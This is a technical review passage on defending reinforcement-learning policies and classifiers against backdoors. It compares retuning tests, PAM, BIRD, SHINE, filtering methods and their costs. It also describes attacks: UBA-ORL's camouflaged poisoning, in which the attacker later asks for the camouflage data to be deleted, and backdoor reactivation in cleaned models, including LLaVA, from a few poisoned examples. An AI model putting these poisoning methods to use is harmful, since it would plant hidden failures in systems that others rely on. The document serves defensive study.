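The table shows attack success averaged over the four backdoors for one type of network. ANP disables neurons that seem sensitive to the backdoor, and BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the network against it.

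| Model | Before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never-poisoned | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Fine-tuned on the true trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| PAM | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |

Only two methods passed, fine-tuning on the true trigger and Min and colleagues' own method, PAM. I-BAU did worst. With a trigger blended across the whole image, a single poisoned example took I-BAU's classifier from 5.8% to 100%, while the never-poisoned classifier reached 8.1%. This is the clearest evidence from classifiers that adversarial training against a reconstructed perturbation can suppress a backdoor without removing it.

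It also conflicts with the activation test, where I-BAU was among the better defences. The two studies used different networks and poisoning rates, and mostly different backdoors, so the comparison is rough. But I-BAU may well change the activations a lot and still leave the weights close to a point where the backdoor works.

Min and colleagues tested this idea by mixing the weights of the backdoored and cleaned models:

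W(t) = (1 − t) · W(backdoored) + t · W(cleaned)

The mixture is the cleaned model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. For the classifier fine-tuned on the true trigger, attack success stayed low until the mixture was more than 80% backdoored. The other cleaned classifiers tended to regain over 20% attack success by about the halfway point. The trigger no longer worked on these classifiers after cleaning, but a small change toward the backdoored model brought the backdoor back.

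PAM (path-aware minimisation) tries to lengthen that step. It trains on the triggers that BTI-DBF reconstructs, but at each update it moves the weights part of the way back towards the backdoored model, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the current weights:

gradient taken at W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

where W₀ is the backdoored model and ρ the size of the step. This is rather like adversarial training with the disturbance applied to the weights, because the model has to behave well even when something pushes it towards its old backdoor.

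BTI-DBF's classifiers relearned the backdoor almost completely, but PAM's relearned very little of it, even though PAM used the same kind of reconstructed trigger. A defender may therefore not need the exact trigger to remove a backdoor. This matters for BIRD, which also trains against an imperfect reconstruction of the trigger.

Min and colleagues set PAM's ρ to 0.5 for two of the backdoors and 0.9 for the other two, but a real defender wouldn't know which backdoor was present. The results changed little once ρ was above 0.3, and they suggest choosing it by watching accuracy on clean images. PAM was also weaker in a few cases. With an invisible trigger that differs for each image, retuning raised attack success to about 14% on a larger network and on Tiny ImageNet.

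The October 2026 paper on vision-language models applied a similar test to LLaVA-1.5, which describes images and answers questions about them. The planted backdoor made it output a fixed phrase when a patch appeared. After applying each defense, the researchers trained the model on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. As few as 50 examples restored high attack success in models cleaned by two pruning methods, Fine-Pruning and CLP. Attack success rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify.

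CLP's result shouldn't count as a backdoor coming back, because its models still had attack success of 51% and 60% before the retraining. Fine-Pruning's result does count, because its models had only 0.6% and 3.7%. However, 50 examples is not such a small dose, since it equals a sixth of the 300 poisoned examples that the attackers used to plant the backdoor. In Min and colleagues' test, the dose was at most a 250th. The experiment also has no never-poisoned model to show how quickly a fresh backdoor would form. OrthoPurify's slow rise partly makes up for this, because if 50 examples were enough to teach any model the backdoor, its attack success should have risen quickly too.

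A retuning test on cleaned control policies would need many training runs, because results from a few runs can differ widely by chance. Suppose nine of ten cleaned policies relearn the backdoor from a given amount of poisoned training, and five of ten never-poisoned policies learn it. A difference at least that large would occur about 14% of the time even if both groups were equally susceptible. With 40 policies in each group and the same proportions, it would very rarely occur by chance.

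Reinforcement learning adds a subtler problem, because a policy learns slowly about actions it rarely tries. Suppose retraining has lowered the probability of the target action on triggered frames to 0.01, while a never-poisoned policy takes it with probability 0.3. The push towards an action is proportional to p(1 − p), as in the earlier lava calculation, so it is initially about 21 times as strong for the never-poisoned policy. The cleaned policy could then relearn more slowly even if its backdoor neurons were intact, and wrongly pass the test. Researchers could avoid this by making both policies take the target action equally often on triggered frames, or by training both on the same recorded actions.

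### A backdoor masked by other data

A backdoored policy can pass a test with the true trigger even though nobody has tried to clean it. In *UBA-ORL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) study policies trained on fixed sets of recordings from many contributors. The attacker contributes two batches with the same trigger and equally high rewards. One pairs the trigger with harmful actions, as in BAFFLE, and the other pairs it with the original, good actions. The second batch camouflages the first because the policy is trained on conflicting examples of what to do when the trigger appears. The attacker later asks the data's owner to delete the second batch, a request that privacy rules may allow contributors to make.

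The experiments used two simulated walking robots and three learning algorithms (TD3+BC, BCQ and IQL). The trigger appeared for up to ten steps in a row. On average, it reduced the policies' return by 10.1% before the deletion and by 33.5% after it. As a control, the researchers deleted an equal amount of clean data instead. The table gives the average return lost to the trigger over 100 episodes. Without the trigger, the original policies' returns ranged from about 1,700 to 3,600.

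| Robot and algorithm | Before deletion | Clean data deleted | Camouflage deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 173 | 244 | 934 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 663 | 405 | 1,626 |
| Hopper, IQL | 936 | 787 | 1,110 |
| Walker2d, TD3+BC | 131 | 219 | 786 |
| Walker2d, BCQ | −106 | −303 | 877 |
| Walker2d, IQL | 217 | −154 | 464 |

Deleting the camouflage increased the loss caused by the trigger in all six cases, and deleting clean data never had a comparable effect. But the camouflage worked badly for Hopper with IQL, where the trigger already reduced the policy's return by 26% before any deletion. For Walker2d with BCQ, the loss grew because the return without the trigger rose from 1,716 to 2,654, while the return with the trigger barely changed, from 1,822 to 1,777.

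Another comparison in the paper suggests that chance or the choice of settings plays a large part. The researchers trained policies on BAFFLE-style data with 10% harmful recordings and no camouflage, and these policies lost only 16.0% on average. After the camouflage is deleted, the UBA-ORL datasets contain less of the same kind of poison (2.5% to 5%), yet the loss is twice as large. The researchers chose the mix of poison separately for each robot and algorithm, which may explain some of the difference. The direction of the effect seems well supported, but its size is much less certain.

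This differs from a failed defence in where the backdoor is stored. When I-BAU fails the retuning test, something in the cleaned model's weights makes relearning easy. In UBA-ORL's main experiment, the owner deletes the camouflage and trains a new policy on the remaining data. The new policy inherits no weights from the old one, so its backdoor must come from the dataset. It was there from the start, but the camouflage had stopped the first policy from learning it fully.

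The researchers also tried TrajDeleter, which edits the existing policy instead of starting again. In three cases, the loss was between −9% and 13% before the edit and between 25% and 33% after it. This looks more like a reactivation, but it doesn't show that the first policy contained a dormant backdoor, because TrajDeleter also trains the policy further on the remaining data, which includes the harmful recordings.

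A pass applies only to the weights that were tested, not to the data used to train them. An owner who deletes data and retrains has a new policy and needs to test it again. The same is true for an owner who fine-tunes a cleaned model, as with the pirate-trained language models.

### Which tests researchers have run

The table covers BIRD (Chen and colleagues), SHINE (Yuan and colleagues) and PolicyCleanse (Guo and colleagues). The entries for latent adversarial training refer to Sheshadri and colleagues' work on language models. A dash means no published result seems to exist.

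| Test | BIRD | SHINE | PolicyCleanse | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never-poisoned model given the same trigger | – | Yes | – | – |
| Altered versions of the trigger | Only with a new backdoor for each version | Only with a new backdoor for each version | Varied trigger lengths, but unclear whether on the same cleaned policy | – |
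| Activations compared with the backdoored original | Only between two triggers, not before and after cleaning | – | – | – |
| Retraining on poisoned examples | – | – | – | Only for unlearned knowledge, not for backdoors |

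## What the defence costs on the ordinary task

A useful defence has to leave the policy able to do its job. Counting how often the trigger works is not enough to test this, because a policy that never moves will never walk into the lava and would pass. The defence should also finish in a reasonable time and do little harm to a policy that never had a backdoor, because owners often can't tell whether theirs has one.

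### Ordinary performance after BIRD

For each task, Chen and colleagues tested five backdoored policies without the trigger, before and after BIRD and after clean fine-tuning. The table gives averages with standard deviations. The first four rows are game scores and the rest are win rates.

| Task | Before | Clean fine-tuning | BIRD | Relative change with BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 ± 37 | 317 ± 39 | 320 ± 35 | +7% |
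| Space Invaders | 610 ± 97 | 614 ± 104 | 529 ± 92 | −13% |
| Q\*bert | 13,488 ± 1,897 | 13,151 ± 2,233 | 13,389 ± 2,452 | −1% |
| Seaquest | 1,719 ± 107 | 1,785 ± 98 | 1,741 ± 73 | +1% |
| StarCraft (QMIX) | 74.4% ± 2.5 | 73.6% ± 2.6 | 70.2% ± 1.3 | −6% |
| StarCraft (COMA) | 93.0% ± 2.2 | 90.5% ± 5.4 | 89.2% ± 3.8 | −4% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52.8% ± 4.5 | 53.5% ± 1.7 | 48.2% ± 1.8 | −9% |
| Sumo | 28.9% ± 3.6 | 30.1% ± 2.8 | 27.2% ± 1.3 | −6% |
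| Ant race | 49.7% ± 4.8 | 50.6% ± 4.4 | 44.2% ± 3.2 | −11% |

The largest relative drop, in Space Invaders, could easily be chance. The drop is 81, and its standard error is √((97² + 92²)/5), or about 60, if we treat the two sets of scores as independent. Other Space Invaders policies, with different triggers or amounts of poison, averaged from 471 to 636 after BIRD. The gain in Breakout is also small enough to be chance. The 4.2-point drop for QMIX is more than three standard errors, and the 5.5-point drop in the ant race is about two.

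The pattern across tasks is more convincing. Win rates fell in all five multi-agent tasks, and BIRD's policies did worse than the fine-tuned ones in each, so extra training alone doesn't explain the loss. The cause could be the neuron reset or the training on triggered frames. Chen and colleagues' experiment without the reset doesn't show which, because it only covers play with the trigger.

Whether this price is worth paying depends on how often the trigger appears. In the ant race, BIRD costs 5.5 points in ordinary games and gains 20.6 points in triggered ones. If every lost game matters equally, BIRD helps overall only when the trigger appears in more than

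5.5 / (5.5 + 20.6) ≈ 21%

of games. For QMIX, the break-even point is about 6%. Triggered failures are often much worse than ordinary ones, though. If a triggered loss in the ant race did ten times the damage of an ordinary loss, the break-even point would fall to 2.6%.

Yu and colleagues also list ordinary scores for BIRD, but like their triggered scores, these match the original paper's suspiciously well. In both papers, BIRD's relative change is +7.4% in Breakout and −13.3% in Space Invaders.

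### SHINE and direct retraining

SHINE does better on the ordinary task, for backdoored policies and for policies that never had a backdoor. The table gives Yuan and colleagues' scores for the first three games and win rates for the rest, all measured without the trigger.

| Task | Backdoored, before | Backdoored, direct retraining | Backdoored, SHINE | Never-poisoned, before | Never-poisoned, SHINE |
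|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.680 | 0.286 | 0.734 | 0.778 | 0.769 |
| Breakout | 22.3 | 21.8 | 25.4 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
| Space Invaders | 685 | 723 | 835 | 836 | 838 |
| StarCraft (QMIX) | 99.6% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| StarCraft (COMA) | 96.3% | 96.9% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 97.9% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 49.8% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 51.2% | 51.5% |
| Sumo | 29.3% | 23.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 35.7% |
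| Ant race | 52.0% | 51.0% | 52.9% | 54.5% | 53.8% |

Direct retraining reduced the Pong score by 58% and performance in You-Shall-Not-Pass by 11.4 points. SHINE reduced a backdoored policy's performance by at most 0.4 points. But its advantage in Pong depends on the attack. Against the backdoor that makes the policy act randomly, SHINE's policies averaged 0.574 in ordinary Pong, compared with 0.560 for directly retrained policies.

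Yuan and colleagues suspect that SHINE's gains come from better generalisation. Judging by the table, SHINE may simply have repaired some of the damage done by the attack. Before cleaning, the backdoored policies scored below the never-poisoned ones in all eight tasks, by 18% in Space Invaders. The cleaned policies still scored slightly below the never-poisoned ones in seven of the eight.

SHINE did little harm to policies that had never been poisoned. The largest relative drop, 4.5% in Breakout, was smaller than the variation between runs. An owner could therefore apply SHINE without first deciding whether the policy has a backdoor. Chen and colleagues don't report testing BIRD's removal step on clean policies, so we don't know how much a false alarm would harm one. The clean Q\*bert policy that BIRD's detector wrongly flagged would have lost some of its most active neurons and then been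 trained against a pattern that was never a trigger.

A bad trigger search also damages ordinary play. When Yuan and colleagues ran SHINE's retraining with triggers from Neural Cleanse, the Space Invaders score without the trigger fell from 685 to 302, and the Pong score fell to 0.136. The wrong trigger probably made the algorithm treat many ordinary frames as triggered, which allowed retraining to change the policy's behaviour on them.

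### Staying close to the old policy

To limit how far the policy's actions on clean frames can move, BIRD and SHINE both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an old policy π and a new policy π̂ in the same state, it is

KL(π‖π̂) = sum over actions a of π(a) · log( π(a) / π̂(a) )

and it equals zero if the two policies give every action the same probability. Suppose the old lava policy turns left with probability 0.9 and goes forward with probability 0.1. If retraining changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.037. SHINE's usual limit is 0.01, which would allow the probability of turning left to fall only to about 0.85.

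Both papers justify the limit with essentially the same inequality:

|return of π̂ − return of π| ≤ C · (largest KL divergence in any state)

If C is a fixed number, C times the divergence can't bound the change in return for small policy changes. In a one-step task, for example, turning left might earn 1 and going forward 0. Raising the probability of turning left from 0.5 to 0.51 changes the return by 0.01 and gives a divergence of about 0.0002, so C must be at least 50. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.501 requires a C of at least 500, and the smaller the change, the larger C must be.

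A version with a square root does hold:

|change in return| ≤ (range of Q) / (1 − γ) · √(largest KL divergence / 2)

The square root is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two sets of action probabilities. Multiplying it by the range of Q gives the largest loss the change can cause at one step, and dividing by 1 − γ sums that loss over the discounted steps.

This bound is very loose because it assumes the worst possible change at every step. In LavaWorld, Q ranges from 0 to about 1 and γ is 0.99. A divergence of 0.01 therefore gives a bound of 100 × 0.071, or about 7.1, even though the return can't change by more than 1.

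SHINE also limits the average divergence over clean states, not the largest. If the average over 100 states is 0.01, the policy could be unchanged in 99 of them and have a divergence of 1 in the other. In that state, the probability of turning left could fall from 0.9 to about 0.24. This would be disastrous if the state were the square before the lava.

The limit still seems to work in practice, but only if the defender sets it well. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 cut SHINE's ordinary Pong score from 0.734 to 0.333, close to the 0.286 from direct retraining. The triggered score barely changed, so a defender who tested only with the trigger would have missed the damage. Yuan and colleagues call the method insensitive to small changes in the limit, which is hard to reconcile with these scores.

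Staying close to the old policy is safe only on frames without the trigger. Suppose the backdoored policy walks into lava with probability 0.99 when it sees a patch. If the 0.01 limit applied to that frame too, the probability could fall only to about 0.97, and the limit would preserve the backdoor. This risk is greatest when the trigger can occur naturally, like the cross of lava squares, because the defender's supposedly clean episodes may contain it.

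SHINE has the opposite problem when the attacker's trigger is on every frame, because its only clean frames are then the artificial ones it makes by covering the trigger. In that test, the ordinary Breakout score after SHINE was 20.4, compared with 25.4 in the usual test and 22.3 before any defence.

### What robustness to small disturbances costs

SA-PPO, ATLA and RADIAL train policies to withstand small disturbances, not triggers, but their results show how adversarial training can affect ordinary control. The table gives average rewards without an attack. The ATLA column is for the version with memory and the SA penalty.

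| Robot | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 3,705 | 3,291 | 3,449 |
| Walker2D | 4,472 | 4,487 | 3,842 | 4,178 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 3,632 | 6,157 | 6,289 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 4,292 | 5,359 | 5,469 |

The effect on ordinary-task reward varies widely. SA-PPO reduced reward by 49% on HalfCheetah but increased it by 17% on Hopper. Training against a learned attacker reduced reward much less than SA-PPO did on HalfCheetah and Ant, but more on Walker2D. Reward also depends on the strength of the penalty. At the largest value tested, SA-PPO's reward on Hopper was only 1,436.

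On Atari games, Oikarinen and colleagues found almost no loss of performance. RADIAL's version of Q-learning scored 1,350 on BankHeist, compared with 1,326 after ordinary training, and 44,495 on RoadRunner, compared with 43,390. The score fell in only one of four games, Freeway, from 33.9 to 33.2.

Tests of RADIAL on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, suggest that it lowers reward partly because the agent memorises less of the training levels. On those levels, RADIAL reduced the average reward by 7% in Fruitbot, 14% in CoinRun and 24% in Jumper. On the full range of levels, the losses in Fruitbot and CoinRun disappeared, and the loss in Jumper shrank to 9%.

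These results date from 2020 and 2021, and researchers are still working on the same trade-off. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) lists adversarial training among the most widely studied defences against disturbed observations. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that attack strength is hard to set because disturbances compound over an episode, so strong attacks can make the task unsolvable, while weak ones add little robustness. If an attack caused a fatal mistake on 5% of steps, an agent would survive a 20-step run through LavaWorld 36% of the time. At 20% of steps, it would survive about 1% of the time and have almost no successes to learn from.

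### Filtering what the policy sees

A filter doesn't change the policy's weights, so it can't cause forgetting of the task. It can still greatly reduce performance on the task by changing the policy's observations or actions.

Safe-subspace projection, which Bharti and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the observations. The defender collects clean frames, finds the directions in which they vary most, and projects each new frame onto those directions. Suppose a frame has three pixels, and the third is always black in clean play. The projection keeps the first two and resets the third to black, which erases a white trigger there. But if the defender keeps too few directions, the projection might also erase the second pixel, which could show the ball.

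In Chen and colleagues' tests, projection reduced the ordinary Q\*bert score from 13,488 to 4,941, a loss of 63%. Scores fell by 52% in Breakout, 61% in Space Invaders and 46% in Seaquest. They suspect that projection distorts clean frames.

These figures come from the developers of a rival method, and the settings may partly explain them. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, found that projection preserved the Breakout score with 32,768 sample frames and 20,000 retained directions. Projection still failed against a trigger that looked like a missing tile in the game's wall, because it treated the trigger as ordinary variation.

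A detector trained on the policy's internal activations in a version of LavaWorld caught up to 92% of triggered episodes and raised false alarms in 3% of clean ones. If each alarm hands control to a person, that means about 30 unnecessary interruptions in every 1,000 clean episodes.

### Filtering what the policy does

BehaviorGuard leaves the observations alone and checks the policy's action probabilities. At each step it calculates a drift score,

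½ · sum over actions of [ (probability now − usual probability) / usual standard deviation ]²

Suppose a policy's usual probabilities for forward, left and right are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the probability of forward rises to 1, the score is ½ · (4 + 1 + 1) = 3. BehaviorGuard flags the step if its score is higher than 95% of the scores from clean runs. After five flagged steps in a row, it replaces the policy's action half the time until a step is not flagged.

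By design, about 5% of ordinary steps exceed the threshold. Neighbouring steps tend to be similar, so these flagged steps are likely to come in runs. If they were scattered at random, five in a row would almost never happen. If they always came in runs of 20, the filter would be active on 16 of every 20 flagged steps, or 4% of all steps, and would replace 2% of ordinary actions.

BehaviorGuard replaces an action with the most common one at the same step number in clean runs. In LavaWorld, if the agent goes forward on step six in most clean runs, BehaviorGuard could send it forward on that step even when lava is straight ahead. Choosing the replacement based on the current state would be safer.

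Yu and colleagues report almost no loss from their filter, BehaviorGuard. Without the trigger, its largest drop in win rate across the five multi-agent tasks was 0.6 points, and scores rose in all four Atari games. The average Breakout score rose from 445 to 465, a small gain relative to the standard deviation of over 100. They acknowledge that the filter may need recalibrating when the policy or its opponents change, so the losses may not stay small.

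### Computing time

Retraining takes a long time but is done once, while filtering adds time whenever the policy runs. Yu and colleagues timed both on Atari games. Their totals include the time to run the policy for the two filters but not for BIRD and SHINE, so the table lists that time separately.

| Defence | One-off preparation | Running 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.8 minutes |
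| BIRD | 1.3 hours | 13.8 minutes |
| SHINE | 6.8 hours | 13.6 minutes |
| Safe-subspace projection | 0.9 hours | 77 minutes |
| BehaviorGuard | 19 minutes | 16.2 minutes |

BehaviorGuard makes the policy about 18% slower, adding roughly 2.5 minutes per 1,000 episodes. Its total added time exceeds BIRD's after about 25,000 episodes and SHINE's after about 156,000. For a controller that makes decisions in real time, the delay at each step may matter more than the total. Projection made the policy more than five times slower.

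How long a defence takes also depends heavily on the set-up. Vyas and colleagues found that projection took several days, longer than training the agent, perhaps because they used many more frames than Yu and colleagues, whose test used ten episodes. SHINE took 17 hours in its original tests, 12 to find the trigger and 5 to retrain. Robust training is also slow. RADIAL took 17 hours and SA-DQN took 35 on the same hardware, including ordinary training.

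### Retrain, filter or start again?

Yuan and colleagues defend SHINE's 17 hours as normal for training an agent on these tasks. But if cleaning a policy takes as long as training a new one, many owners would do better to retrain from scratch. Retraining requires no trigger search and keeps nothing from the old weights. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, never-poisoned policies also matched or beat the cleaned ones on almost every ordinary task. Retraining does require rewards, a simulator and training software that the attacker hasn't touched.

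Retraining makes more sense when the original training was too expensive to repeat, as with large robot models, and the defender has found a convincing trigger. SHINE is the better choice if the owner has recordings of triggered failures, and BIRD is better if there are none but the original value network is available. The owner should decide in advance how much ordinary performance to give up, then play enough games to measure the loss. Near a 50% win rate, measuring a change to within 2 percentage points takes about 4,800 games before cleaning and 4,800 after.

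A filter is the main option when the owner can't change the weights or can't find a trigger. It needs a safe fallback, such as stopping the robot or calling an operator, and someone has to recalibrate it when conditions change. Because BehaviorGuard takes only about 19 minutes to set up on an Atari game, it could also protect a policy while the owner trains a replacement.
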